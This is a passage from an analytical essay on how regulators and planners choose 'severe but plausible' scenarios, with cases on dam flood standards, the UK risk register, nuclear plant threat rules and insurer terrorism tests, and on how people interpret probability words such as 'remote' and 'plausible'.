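| 1 in 10,000 | 1.6 | 7.5 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.16 | 6 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.016 | 63 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0016 | 625 years |

The committee warned that a 1 in 10,000 chance, though it sounds tiny to someone who lives below one dam, would mean roughly two dams a year subject to catastrophic failure across the country. It thought society would probably not accept this.

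The National Academies call the old standard successful because dams very rarely fail in floods larger than those they were designed for. If 16,000 dams have stood for an average of 50 years, that is 800,000 dam-years, and a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of failure would have produced about 80 failures. The rarity of failures suggests that the true average chance is lower, or that dams often survive more rain than their designers allowed for. An earlier Academies review, in 1994, found no compelling reason for immediate widespread changes, partly because no clearly better method existed. Engineers can evidently build safe dams without stating a probability, but without one they can't easily tell which dams are the least safe, or how much safety they would lose by relaxing the standard.

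A warming climate makes these cut-offs harder to set. Air can hold about 7% more water for each degree Celsius of warming. Suppose that every storm becomes 7% heavier and that extreme rainfall follows a power law with α equal to 10. The frequency of rain above any fixed depth would then almost double, because 1.07¹⁰ is about 1.97. A regulator would have to raise the cut-off depth by 7% to keep the probability of exceeding it the same, and would otherwise accept almost twice the risk.

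Australian guidance has assigned probabilities to these estimates since 1987 because storms could conceivably exceed them. Several US dam agencies have also moved towards risk-based decisions, which require a curve relating flood size to frequency. But rainfall records cover only about 10 to 100 years, while the storms in question have return periods of 10,000 to 10 million years. The committee hopes to fill the gap with long climate model runs, so the probabilities will depend heavily on how well the models simulate storms that nobody has observed.

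The United States has not yet switched. In December 2025, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's project page, *Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation Modernization*, still gave the "meteorologically possible" definition. According to the page, updated estimates could arrive by June 2030 if the work was fully funded. In October 2026, Mahoney (2026) reported in *Project Updates* that a planned working group would have a subcommittee on the definition, and that the first of the new simulations should be complete by mid-2027. She had warned in late 2025 that it was unclear what would replace the project's funding after September 2026.

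### The UK's reasonable worst case

The UK government publishes a National Risk Register, which lists emergencies that could seriously affect the country. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst case", the worst version that remains after they exclude highly unlikely ones. They then rate how likely that scenario is. Officials therefore judge likelihood twice, first when they choose the scenario and again when they rate it.

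The 2023 register rates likelihood from 1 to 5, over five years for accidents and natural hazards and over two years for attacks. The return periods below are converted from the five-year figures, assuming that events occur independently and at a steady rate.

| Rating | Chance within five years | Return period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | More than 2,500 years |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 500 to 2,500 years |
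| 3 | 1% to 5% | 97 to 500 years |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 17 to 97 years |
| 5 | Above 25% | Less than 17 years |

In the register's pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill and up to 840,000 people die. Officials gave it a likelihood score of 4, which means they expect a pandemic like this about once every 17 to 97 years.

Only the second use of likelihood has numbers, and its lowest band has no lower limit, so a scenario with a return period of 10,000 years could still appear in the register. "Highly unlikely" therefore can't mean rarer than a fixed frequency that applies to every risk. It seems to mean unlikely compared with other versions of the same risk, and the officials responsible for each risk have to decide where to set the cut-off.

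The same hazard can get different likelihood ratings depending on how severe a scenario officials choose. Suppose a hazard kills at least 100 people about once in ten years, and its frequency follows a power law with α equal to 1.5. A scenario with 100 deaths has a 39% chance within five years and scores 5. With 1,000 deaths, the chance is 1.6% and the score is 3. With 10,000 deaths, the chance is 0.05% and the score is 1. A minister who compares two risks by their likelihood ratings may therefore partly be comparing how extreme a scenario each team of officials chose.

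The 2017 register shows how a cut-off can exclude a severe event. It treated new infectious diseases separately from pandemic influenza, and its scenario for a new disease had up to 100 deaths. COVID-19 later killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. One pandemic can't prove that officials misjudged the odds, and their influenza scenario did involve hundreds of thousands of deaths. But anyone who relied on the entry for new diseases would have prepared for a small outbreak.

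The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the government's method, recommended using several scenarios for a risk instead of one. In its first report, published in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry also recommended that the government assess a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on single reasonable worst cases. For the invented hazard, officials could list all three scenarios with their ratings of 5, 3 and 1 to show readers roughly how quickly the likelihood falls as the death toll rises. Officials would still have to decide where the list ends, but that decision would matter much less.

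## Scenarios with a deliberate attacker

Guarding a railway station may well change the chances that terrorists attack it and that they attack somewhere else, whereas strengthening a bridge doesn't change the chance of an earthquake. A planner therefore can't look up how often attacks of a given severity happen and then decide how to defend against them. The frequency λ(*s*) becomes λ(*s*, *d*), where *d* stands for the defences and what the attackers know about them.

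An invented city has two possible targets, a station and a stadium. A hostile group attempts one attack every ten years on average and always picks the place where it expects to kill more people. An attack would kill 100 people at the station or 80 at the stadium. The city publishes a scenario about an attack on the station, then spends its security budget there, which cuts the death toll of an attack there to 40. It could have spread the budget over both places.

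| Defence | Deaths if station attacked | Deaths if stadium attacked | Group's choice | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | Station | 10 |
| Station only | 40 | 80 | Stadium | 8 |
| Both | 60 | 60 | Either | 6 |

A planner who assumed that attacks on the station would stay as frequent would expect protecting it to save six lives a year. It saves only two, because the group attacks the stadium instead. The protection is therefore 20% effective rather than 60%, and its break-even probability is three times as high as she thought. Protecting the station also changes the likelihood that the city assumed when it chose the scenario, from one attack on the station every ten years to none.

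Displacement has less effect on the frequency of a whole class of attacks. Attacks that kill at least 80 people still happen once in ten years after the city protects the station. But that frequency also depends on the defences, because it falls to zero if the city protects both places. A real group might also give up or move to another city.

### A truck bomb for insurers

The rating agency A.M. Best, which judges whether insurers can pay their claims, has long tested them against a hypothetical bomb of fixed size. It asked insurers with substantial business exposed to terrorism to estimate their losses from a truck bomb of about five or six tons, exploding when buildings were fullest (Carrier Management, 2013). It then tested their capital as if the federal programme that shares insurers' terrorism losses did not exist. Of the 226 insurers or insurance groups with a material exposure, 34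 failed (PropertyCasualty360, 2013).

A.M. Best fixes the size of the bomb, but it also assumes a probability of attack. Holzberger (2017), in *Evaluating Loss Scenarios and Stress Tests to Determine Insurer Financial Strength Ratings*, explained that the agency's standard capital model assumes a 10% chance each year of an attack with a bomb of this size. The model divides that chance among three tiers of US cities, with 6% for the tier at greatest perceived risk, 3% for the second and 1% for the third.

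The model then multiplies each tier's probability by the number of places where the insurer has a large exposure. In Holzberger's example, an insurer has 3 such places in the first tier, 10 in the second and 80 in the third. The expected number of attacks on those places would be

3 × 0.06 + 10 × 0.03 + 80 × 0.01 = 1.28 a year,

although the model assumes only a 10% chance of any large attack. So the 10% seems to work mainly as a weight that penalises insurers with many large exposures. It isn't a usable forecast for any one insurer.

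In the stress test, A.M. Best drops the 10% and subtracts the insurer's loss from its capital as if the bomb had gone off. But likelihood still affects the result through the tiers. The agency counts the areas where an attack would cost the insurer more than 20% of its surplus, which is roughly its capital. To pass, an insurer must have fewer than ten such areas in the whole country, fewer than six in the top two tiers and fewer than three in the top tier.

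Slides from A.M. Best (2024) give more recent criteria for judging the results. If an insurer's capital assessment started at "strong" or better, the agency will typically tolerate a fall of two levels, as long as the insurer passes the concentration test and has "financial flexibility" (broadly, other sources of money). The agency tolerates one level less for each of these two conditions the insurer doesn't meet.

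Holzberger gave no reason for choosing five or six tons. That is more than twice the size of the 1995 Oklahoma City bomb, which was equivalent to 4,800 pounds of TNT. The Oklahoma City bomb was the largest vehicle bomb used in the United States as of *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Insurers could have modelled something much worse. The standard weapons in AIR Worldwide's *The AIR Model for Terrorism*, a brochure for commercial software, include truck bombs of 6, 10 and 25 tons and nuclear devices of up to 50 kilotons.

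A.M. Best may have thought larger bombs too unlikely to include, or it may have wanted a test that some insurers pass and others fail. A nuclear explosion in a large city would probably ruin most insurers with much business there, so testing for one would do little to distinguish those that had managed their exposure well. If A.M. Best chose the bomb's size for this second reason, the choice is little evidence of how likely it thinks a larger bomb is.

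We can't work out the current frequency from past attacks either. If there had been a 10% chance every year of a bomb this large, the chance of seeing none in the 50 years before GAO's review would have been about 0.5%, so 10% looks too high as an average for that period. But terrorists' aims and methods changed during those years, as did the defences, which makes the average a poor guide to the present.

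### The attack a nuclear plant must repel

The NRC requires nuclear power plants to be able to defend against a specified attacking force, called the design basis threat. The full specification covers the number of attackers, their weapons and tactics, whether they have inside help and the size of any vehicle bomb, but the public sees only a general description. The NRC issued the first one in the late 1970s and tightened it in April 2003, in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

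In setting the design basis threat, Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff consider tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for, rather than the worst attack imaginable. The Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), which put the 2003 changes into regulations, explains that they do this because there is no theoretical limit to the attacks someone could think up.

The staff's method relies openly on frequency. GAO found that the staff screened each weapon or tactic by asking, among other things, how often terrorists had used it, how easily they could get it, and whether they had used it in stable countries or only in war zones. The staff set the number of attackers within the range of most known terrorist cells. They considered a larger group but decided it would be more likely to be caught before it could attack.

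Even counting past attackers required judgment. Some members of the public wanted plants to prepare for 19 attackers, the number who carried out the 11 September attacks. The NRC replied that one official report had described four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI had counted a single act by four teams. An analyst could therefore record one attack by 19 people or four attacks by about five people each. The NRC says it analysed hundreds of terrorist attacks, including the few very large ones, before choosing a number.

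In January 2003 the NRC sent a draft to the nuclear industry and others. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, to several weapons and to the assumption that a violent insider might take part. The NRC's staff then reduced the bomb to the size the Institute had proposed and removed some of the weapons. They kept the violent insider and one weapon they described as a staple of terrorist arsenals since the 1970s. The commissioners, who made the final decision, removed that weapon and one other, and allowed plants to reduce the insider threat through background checks and employee monitoring.

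GAO called the overall process "generally logical and well defined", but noted that the staff had adopted changes the industry wanted although the intelligence had not changed. It concluded that this created the appearance of industry influence on the threat assessment. It also criticised the commissioners for having no explicit criteria for what a private security force could reasonably defend against. GAO recommended that the commissioners adopt such criteria and that a different office handle the industry's comments.

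The NRC replied that it had not made changes solely because of the industry's views, and that its staff had kept analysing the intelligence. It had consulted the industry during that analysis to save time after the 2001 attacks, and had since gone back to finishing the analysis before consulting the industry. It rejected detailed criteria because they would limit the commissioners' discretion, and said that the voting record explained their decisions well enough. GAO disagreed, because the commissioners had emphasised different factors and the memorandum recording their decision gave no reason for removing the two weapons.

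Brian, of the campaign group Project On Government Oversight, went further, telling Congress that GAO's review had detailed "inappropriate influence" by the industry. GAO's evidence doesn't establish that the influence was inappropriate, since the staff sometimes resisted the industry and some of the industry's arguments may have been good. But outsiders can't tell whether the industry persuaded the staff that a large bomb was unlikely or that it was too expensive to defend against.

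The US Department of Energy has its own design basis threat for sites that attackers might sabotage to release radioactive material. GAO found that the Department had used similar intelligence to the NRC's but had included several weapons that the NRC left out, which suggests that the two agencies differed over more than likelihood. GAO later called for a common standard, but the NRC refused, arguing that the sites are different kinds of facilities, as reported in World Nuclear News' *GAO calls for standardized security at US nuclear sites*.

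Defenders can adapt to a scenario too. In one mock attack that GAO watched, some guards left outer posts that covered a gap in the perimeter once they had accounted for as many attackers as the design basis threat included. A real attack might have involved more people. The NRC ordered a second exercise, and the plant's owner spent another $37 million on security before it took place.

### Likelihood, cost and responsibility

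The Institute's objections to the draft combined three arguments. It argued that a vehicle bomb as large as the NRC proposed was improbable. It also argued that some defences were impractical or too expensive, because some sites had too little land to keep vehicles far enough away, and because defending against one of the weapons would cost $1 million to $7 million per site at first and up to $2 million a year after that. Its last argument was that such weapons would indicate an "enemy of the United States", which NRC rules leave to the government. (The NRC wrote that exemption in 1967, when officials worried that Cuba might attack a plant in Florida.)

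A regulator who accepts any one of these arguments will assume a smaller bomb in the scenario. The scenario's severity can therefore reflect how likely the attack is, what the plant can afford or who should pay for the defence, and a reader cannot tell which from the final number.

One way to separate these reasons is to ask what would change the regulator's decision. If she left out a weapon because terrorists rarely use it, evidence that they have started to should lead her to include it. If the reason was cost, a cheaper defence should have the same effect. If she thought the army should deal with the weapon, neither change should matter while the army is responsible for it. One commissioner told GAO that he had supported including one of the disputed weapons because he thought the defence against it was affordable. Cost mattered to him, so his vote doesn't reflect only how likely he thought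 an attack with that weapon was.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2007 rule sets the threat at the largest force that a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against. Some commenters suspected that "reasonably" let the agency consider costs. The agency denied this and agreed that the law forbids it to consider costs when it decides how much protection is adequate. It said it had relied on threat assessments, its own experience and the legal limits on private guards' weapons. This is consistent, but those limits concern what guards can do and don't affect how likely an attack is.

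Air attacks are the clearest case. About 820 of the comments on the rule asked the NRC to consider requiring barriers against aircraft, such as a frame of steel beams around each plant. The NRC refused to include air attacks in the design basis threat, mainly because actively defending against them requires military weapons, which are the Defense Department's responsibility. It added that it was not "discounting the airborne threat", and it required plants to prepare to limit the damage. The omission was therefore not a judgment that air attacks were very unlikely. Public Citizen, a campaign group, argued in court that the standard should not depend on what a private security force can reasonably defend against. The court rejected the challenge in 2009, according to ELR's *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009).

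The NRC did judge the likelihood of an attack when it assessed the environmental effects of a proposed expansion at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. It left out terrorism because it considered an attack "remote and highly speculative". A federal appeals court found this hard to reconcile with the NRC's own thorough review of security (JURIST, *Appeals court rules nuclear plant expansion must be weighed for terror risk*, 2006). The two positions could be compatible if the NRC thought an attack likely enough to justify guards but not further environmental analysis. It would then have needed to explain why the thresholds differed.

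### The case against attack probabilities

The US Department of Homeland Security has promoted a formula that multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the damage it would do. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that the formula can lead to bad decisions even if the experts who supply the probabilities are unbiased and well calibrated. Cox had earlier criticised the formula for other reasons, including that it ignores dependencies among the three factors.

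Publishing the estimates can make them wrong. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood. The attackers avoid the top two because the defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work. The middle attack then becomes the most likely. If the attackers instead choose whatever the defenders rank as most likely to succeed, the ranking comes true even if it was random.

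Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because attackers may also know things that defenders don't. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker who cares only about succeeding has the resources for just one of two attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts each toll to 200,000.

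An attacker who knew only those figures would choose B, so a conventional analysis would recommend defending against B. But the attacker might first find out whether B would work, and switch to A if it wouldn't. Or he might investigate both. Brown and Cox assume that he would then pick A if both would work and give up if neither would. The table gives the expected deaths that follow from their figures.

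| What the attacker finds out first | Chance he attempts A | Chance he attempts B | Deaths if only B is defended | Deaths if both are defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 40% | 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 30% | 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The defender may not know which row applies, so she can't settle on one probability for attack A. Brown and Cox recommend that she consider all the possible probabilities and choose the defence whose worst result is least bad. Here she should defend lightly against both attacks, because expected deaths then never exceed 144,000. Defending only against A would be the worst choice in every row.

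Past success rates can also mislead her when attackers of different skill favour different attacks. In another of their examples, elite attackers succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, and ordinary attackers succeeded 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. A looks more dangerous in the overall figures, where 46% of A attacks and only 11% of B attacks succeeded, because elite attackers carried out most of the A attacks and ordinary ones most of the B attacks. If the defender strengthens her defences against A and the attackers switch to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

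These examples make a strong case against relying on a single probability for each attack, but they don't show that a defender can do without judgments of likelihood. Brown and Cox's solution uses the 30% and 60% chances of success to work out which probabilities are possible. The defender also has to decide which attacks to consider. Suppose attack C would kill ten million people, but no known group seems able to carry it out. If the defender allows any probability for C, up to certainty, C determines the worst case and she should spend most or all of her budget on it. If she leaves C out because it is far-fetched, or caps its probability at a low figure, she is treating it as less likely than A or B.

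Brown and Cox also approve of how the US military assesses infrastructure, which is to consider the worst attacks an adversary could carry out. Planners then don't have to guess what the adversary intends, but they still have to judge what weapons he could obtain and how many people he could organise without being caught. The NRC's staff made a similar judgment when they set the number of attackers.

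Such judgments may only rank attacks by likelihood. A planner can think a truck bomb is more likely than a nuclear device without knowing whether to expect a truck bomb once in 20 years or once in 2,000. The ranking can also change when she acts on it. In the invented city, the station was the more likely target until the city protected it, and then the stadium was. She would have to rank the targets again each time the defences changed.

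## What people mean by "plausible" and "remote"

In March 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who had helped approve the estimate, what odds the analysts had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20 to 80%.

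Kent and a colleague drew up a chart with five bands, running from "almost certainly not" (about 7%) to "almost certain" (about 93%). Some analysts liked it, while others thought it gave language a false precision. By the time Kent published his account in 1964, he had given up on getting everyone to use the same words.

Kent wanted one word, "possible", to carry no odds. Analysts would use it for an event that was neither certain nor impossible, when they couldn't estimate its chances any better than that. It was meant to prompt readers to make contingency plans, which is also the purpose of a stress scenario. But Kent accepted that people also use "possible" for low odds, and "remotely possible" for odds below about 5%.

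### Putting numbers on words

Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials about what such words meant to them. He listed 41 expressions and asked what chance each one conveyed, in steps of 10%. Respondents could also answer that no number was suitable. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of respondents chose a figure within ten percentage points of the most common answer.

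By that test they agreed that "unlikely" meant 10% to 30% and "some slight chance" meant 0% to 20%. They didn't agree on "possibly" or on "serious possibility", for which most answers were between 25% and 95%. The most common answer for "possibly" was 50%, but some of those answers may have come from people who thought the word didn't imply any particular probability. Wark recorded a range as its midpoint, so an answer of "anything from 10% to 90%" became 50%.

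Only one of the 303 respondents rejected numbers for every expression, and all the others gave odds for at least half of the list. This is good evidence that people in this field hear such words as claims about likelihood, although Wark suspected that many who disliked putting numbers on them hadn't replied. The policy officials consistently gave lower odds than the analysts, so they may have been underestimating the risks that analysts were trying to warn them about.

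### One word on four scales

Some organisations have since published definitions. The table compares the definitions of "remote" in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which apply to all US intelligence agencies; the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025); the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, which covers the safety of aircraft systems; and a US accounting standard excerpted in the PCAOB's *AU Section 337B* (1975).

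| Field | What "remote" means |
|---|---|
| US intelligence | 1% to 5% |
| UK intelligence ("remote chance") | Above zero, up to about 5% |
| US aircraft systems | About 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 per flight hour |
| US accounting | The chance is "slight" |

A failure with a 5% chance of happening in each flight hour would be at least 5,000 times as frequent as one the FAA calls "remote", and 50 times as frequent as the most common failures it calls "probable", which happen about once in 1,000 hours.

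Part of this gap comes from the choice of period. Suppose an aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year. A remote failure then has a 0.03% to 3% chance of happening to it in a year, which would also count as remote, or less likely than remote, on the intelligence scales. But an airline with 1,000 such aircraft could have as many as 30 of these failures a year. Readers therefore need a period and a population, as well as a number, to interpret a word like "remote", and the phrase "severe but plausible" doesn't specify any of them.

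Accounting rules generally require a company to disclose a possible loss if its chance is more than remote, but Deloitte's *History of Guidance on Contingencies* notes that the definitions still contain no numerical thresholds. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of losing a large lawsuit. An accountant who used the intelligence agencies' definition of "remote" would disclose it. One who understood "slight" as Wark's respondents understood "some slight chance" could call any chance up to 20% remote and leave the lawsuit out.

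People who plan for disasters need much finer distinctions than "remote" provides. The three lowest likelihood ratings for hazards in the UK's 2023 risk register all cover chances below 5%, so all three would count as a "remote chance" on the intelligence scale. Guidance for an earlier government assessment, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), allowed hazard scenarios with as little as a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years, a thousandth of the 5% limit. By contrast, the University of Massachusetts' *FY 26 Likelihood Rating Scale* (2023) rates any chance up to 25% as "negligible", which would include most of the bank scenarios described earlier.

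### Readers who have the definitions

A published scale helps only if readers use it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, uses "very unlikely" for chances below 10%. Budescu and colleagues showed people eight sentences from its reports, each containing a term from the scale. One group could click a link to see what the terms meant, but did so only about one time in eight. The other group saw the numbers in brackets beside the terms. Answers were consistent with the scale 27% of the time in the first group and 40% in the second.

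In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) ran a similar experiment with 924 members of the public, just over half of them from Australia. Participants read eight statements from US intelligence reports and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers meant. The researchers then measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. If someone thought "very unlikely" meant 1% to 15%, and the official range was 5% to 20%, the two ranges shared 10 of the 19 percentage points they covered together, an overlap of 53%.

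The average overlap was 32% when participants saw only the words and 66% when the official range appeared in brackets. A link to the scale, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, made much less difference. These participants were research volunteers, not officials, so the exact percentages may not apply to a bank's board or a ministry. But in both experiments, numbers worked best inside the sentence, where readers couldn't miss them.

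Participants did worst with "unlikely", which may be partly because the ODNI scale defines the word as 20% to 45%, a higher range than the 10% to 30% that Wark's respondents agreed on. A reader who follows ordinary usage will therefore take an official "unlikely" to mean a lower probability than the analyst intended.

Medical studies have found a similar mismatch. According to *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, people on average took "rare" to mean a 10% risk, though interpretations varied widely. European medicine leaflets use "rare" for side effects that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 people. Several reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* suggest that each person uses these words fairly consistently and that people disagree mainly with one another. But other studies suggest that the same person may interpret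 a word differently depending on how common the event usually is.

Wintle and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, note that the severity of an event can also affect how people interpret a probability word. This matters for a phrase that pairs "severe" with "plausible". A supervisor can't assume that readers will attach the same odds to a plausible delay in payments and a plausible collapse of the banking system.

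### Words that point to extremes

People also use some of these words for outcomes at or beyond the edge of what has happened. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments in which Teigen and colleagues found that people most often associate "unlikely" and "improbable" with outcomes that never occur. For instance, an "improbable" exam grade was one that no student had received, rather than one that a few had. Jenkins and colleagues later found the same tendency when they wrote "unlikely [20% chance]", but it largely disappeared when they put the number first, as in "20% chance [unlikely]".

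A director who reads that a recession is "not likely to materialise" may therefore conclude that it won't happen, although the supervisor may only have meant that it is rarer than an ordinary recession.

The word "can" causes almost the opposite problem. Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, found that people tend to use "can" for the most extreme value in a range, while listeners tend to think the outcome is fairly probable. If designers write that house prices "can" fall by 30%, they may mean that this is about the worst fall they could defend, but readers may think they should expect it.

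### Where "plausible" fits

"Plausible" wasn't among Wark's expressions, and it isn't on the US or UK intelligence scale. But ODNI tells analysts to identify "plausible alternative hypotheses", especially when unlikely events could have large effects, and to discuss the likelihood of each one, among other things. In this usage, an event must be plausible to be considered, but it can still be very unlikely.

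Similar terms suggest very different probabilities for that requirement. In UK intelligence reports, a "realistic possibility" means a chance of about 40% to just under 50%, far higher than anyone would give a typical stress scenario. The FAA comes close to using "implausible" to mean impossible. It generally won't accept that a single failure is extremely improbable (about one in a billion per flight hour, or less). It makes an exception if the physics is "so implausible" that nobody expects the failure ever to occur. An engineer used to that meaning might call almost anything else plausible.

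When officials insisted on estimates that nobody could make, the analysts in Kent's office labelled their answers as assumptions for planning. On one set of tables they printed a warning in red, in case someone separated the numbers from the caveats. They evidently expected readers to mistake an assumption for a forecast. The UK guidance now warns analysts against statements such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", because these imply a judgment without stating it clearly. A stress scenario often has this form, which leaves readers to work out how likely X is.

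The evidence gives some support to the claim that readers infer a probability from the way designers describe a scenario, though most of it concerns words other than "plausible". It also shows that different readers infer different probabilities, so a board can't tell from the word alone what probability a supervisor meant or which events she excluded.

### Why a detailed disaster can seem likelier

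Even people who agree on what the words mean can misjudge a scenario because of how it is told. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked 115 professional forecasters at a 1982 conference about the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The geometric means of the estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

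These estimates break the rule that adding a detail can't make a story more likely. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy, and Tversky and Kahneman also found it in estimates about natural disasters. On average, people gave a 2.2% probability to a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, but 3.1% to an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The invasion and the earthquake each supply a cause, which makes the outcome easier to believe.

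Each forecaster in the two comparisons saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. The experiments therefore show less about human logic, but they are more relevant to stress tests, because a board usually sees one detailed scenario and never the broader event on its own.

The wording of the question also matters. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 65% of people estimated a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When the researchers asked how many men out of 100 fell into each group, only 25% made this error. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* mentions neglect of the conjunction rule as one reason people's numerical probabilities can be inconsistent, and suggests that these numbers may reflect how much support people feel there is for an outcome.

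Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) objected that many participants don't take "probable" in its mathematical sense. When asked which of two descriptions is more probable, participants may reasonably answer a different question, such as which is more believable or makes a better story. Hertwig and Kahneman later ran three experiments together, with Mellers as arbiter, but still disagreed about how much of the effect a change of wording would remove.

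If Hertwig and Gigerenzer are right, the problem for stress tests is at least as serious, because people who take "probable" to mean "believable" are even more likely to take "plausible" that way. A supervisor who asks a panel whether a scenario is plausible, intending to set a minimum frequency, might learn only that the panel found the story convincing.

Imagining an event can also change how likely it seems. Shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978) asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Afterwards, each group thought the result it had imagined was more likely than the other group did. The effect depends on how easily people can picture the event. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students thought they were more likely to catch it if its symptoms were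 easy to imagine, but less likely if the symptoms were vague and hard to imagine.

An exercise can therefore bias judgments in either direction. A vivid account of a housing crash may make it seem more likely than the evidence justifies, while an unfamiliar payments system failure may seem far-fetched because nobody can picture it. A supervisor who wants a panel to judge the likelihood of a £200 million loss should ask before handing out the scenario. The supervisor should ask in how many years out of 1,000 the panel would expect a loss of that size from any cause.

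## Arguments that scenarios can do without probabilities

A panel might refuse to estimate how many years out of 1,000 would include such a loss. Its members could argue that nobody knows, that plausibility has nothing to do with frequency, that the bank can choose a good policy without the answer, or that the question misses the point of the exercise. All of these objections have serious defenders, many of them climate scientists or philosophers of climate science.

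### When any number would be invented

In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century, based on six computer models and a wide range of assumptions. The IPCC gave no probabilities and said that none of the scenarios was the most likely. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, objected in 2001 that people had to assess how likely global warming was in order to combat it. Two months later, *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (Grubler and Nakicenovic, 2001) argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur". Nakicenovic had led the work on the scenarios.

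The argument for refusing to assign probabilities to scenarios is strong. Emissions in 2080 will depend on inventions nobody has made and laws nobody has passed. There is only one 21st century, so no one can count how often centuries like it turn out badly. People may also change what they do in response to a forecast. If experts announced a 15% chance of the highest emissions, the figure would look like a measurement and planners would put it into their formulas, although a different group of experts might have said 3% or 40%.

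But other people will supply probabilities if the designers don't. In 2001, two climate modellers who wanted a probability distribution for future warming treated 35 of the IPCC's scenarios as equally likely. This made the probability of high emissions depend on how many high-emissions scenarios the IPCC's team happened to write. For example, if 7 of the 35 were high, the probability would be 20%, and adding five more high ones would raise it to 30%.

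Katzav (2025), in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, describes a similar problem with estimates of climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles. Scientists who start by treating all values as equally likely get different answers depending on whether they spread the probability over sensitivity alone or over sensitivity and the feedbacks that produce it. Katzav takes this as a reason to avoid probabilities, but it is also a reason for designers to say how likely they think their scenarios are, since they know more about them than the people who will otherwise guess. Schneider followed his own advice in *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways* (Schneider and Mastrandrea, 2005).

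### The retirement of RCP8.5

A later set of scenarios included RCP8.5, a high-emissions pathway in which human activity adds 8.5 watts of heating per square metre by 2100. According to Katzav, the IPCC's fifth assessment gave at least a 66% chance that sea levels would rise by between 0.52 and 0.98 metres by 2100 under RCP8.5. This is a conditional probability, like the 8% default rate in the mortgage lender's stress test. The IPCC gave no probability for RCP8.5 itself.

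Someone who has to build something needs to know both how likely an outcome is under a scenario and how likely the scenario is. Suppose a harbour authority thinks that sea levels have a 20% chance of rising by more than a metre under RCP8.5 and almost no chance otherwise. The harbour's overall risk of such a rise is about 10% if RCP8.5 has a 50% chance of happening, but only about 0.4% if RCP8.5 has a 2% chance.

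Critics began to question whether RCP8.5 and its successor, SSP5-8.5, were plausible. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (April 2026), Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues set out the scenarios for the next round of climate modelling, which will feed into the IPCC's seventh assessment. Their highest scenario is lower than SSP5-8.5, because they judged that emissions that high "have become implausible".

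Van Vuuren and colleagues still decline to give probabilities. Several research groups have recently produced probabilistic forecasts of emissions, but these depend on methods and judgments that other researchers don't widely share. This argument from deep uncertainty is reasonable, but Van Vuuren and colleagues also define a plausible scenario as one with "a non-negligible likelihood of occurring". They dropped the old high-emissions pathway because of trends in the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. These developments make the old pathway less likely but not impossible, since governments could repeal their climate policies and burn far more coal.

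The new High scenario has to be "as high as plausible", and Van Vuuren and colleagues expect people to consider it less likely than the scenarios in the middle of the range. So they set a minimum likelihood, used it to choose the top scenario and ranked that scenario as less likely than others without giving a number, which is close to what the thesis predicts.

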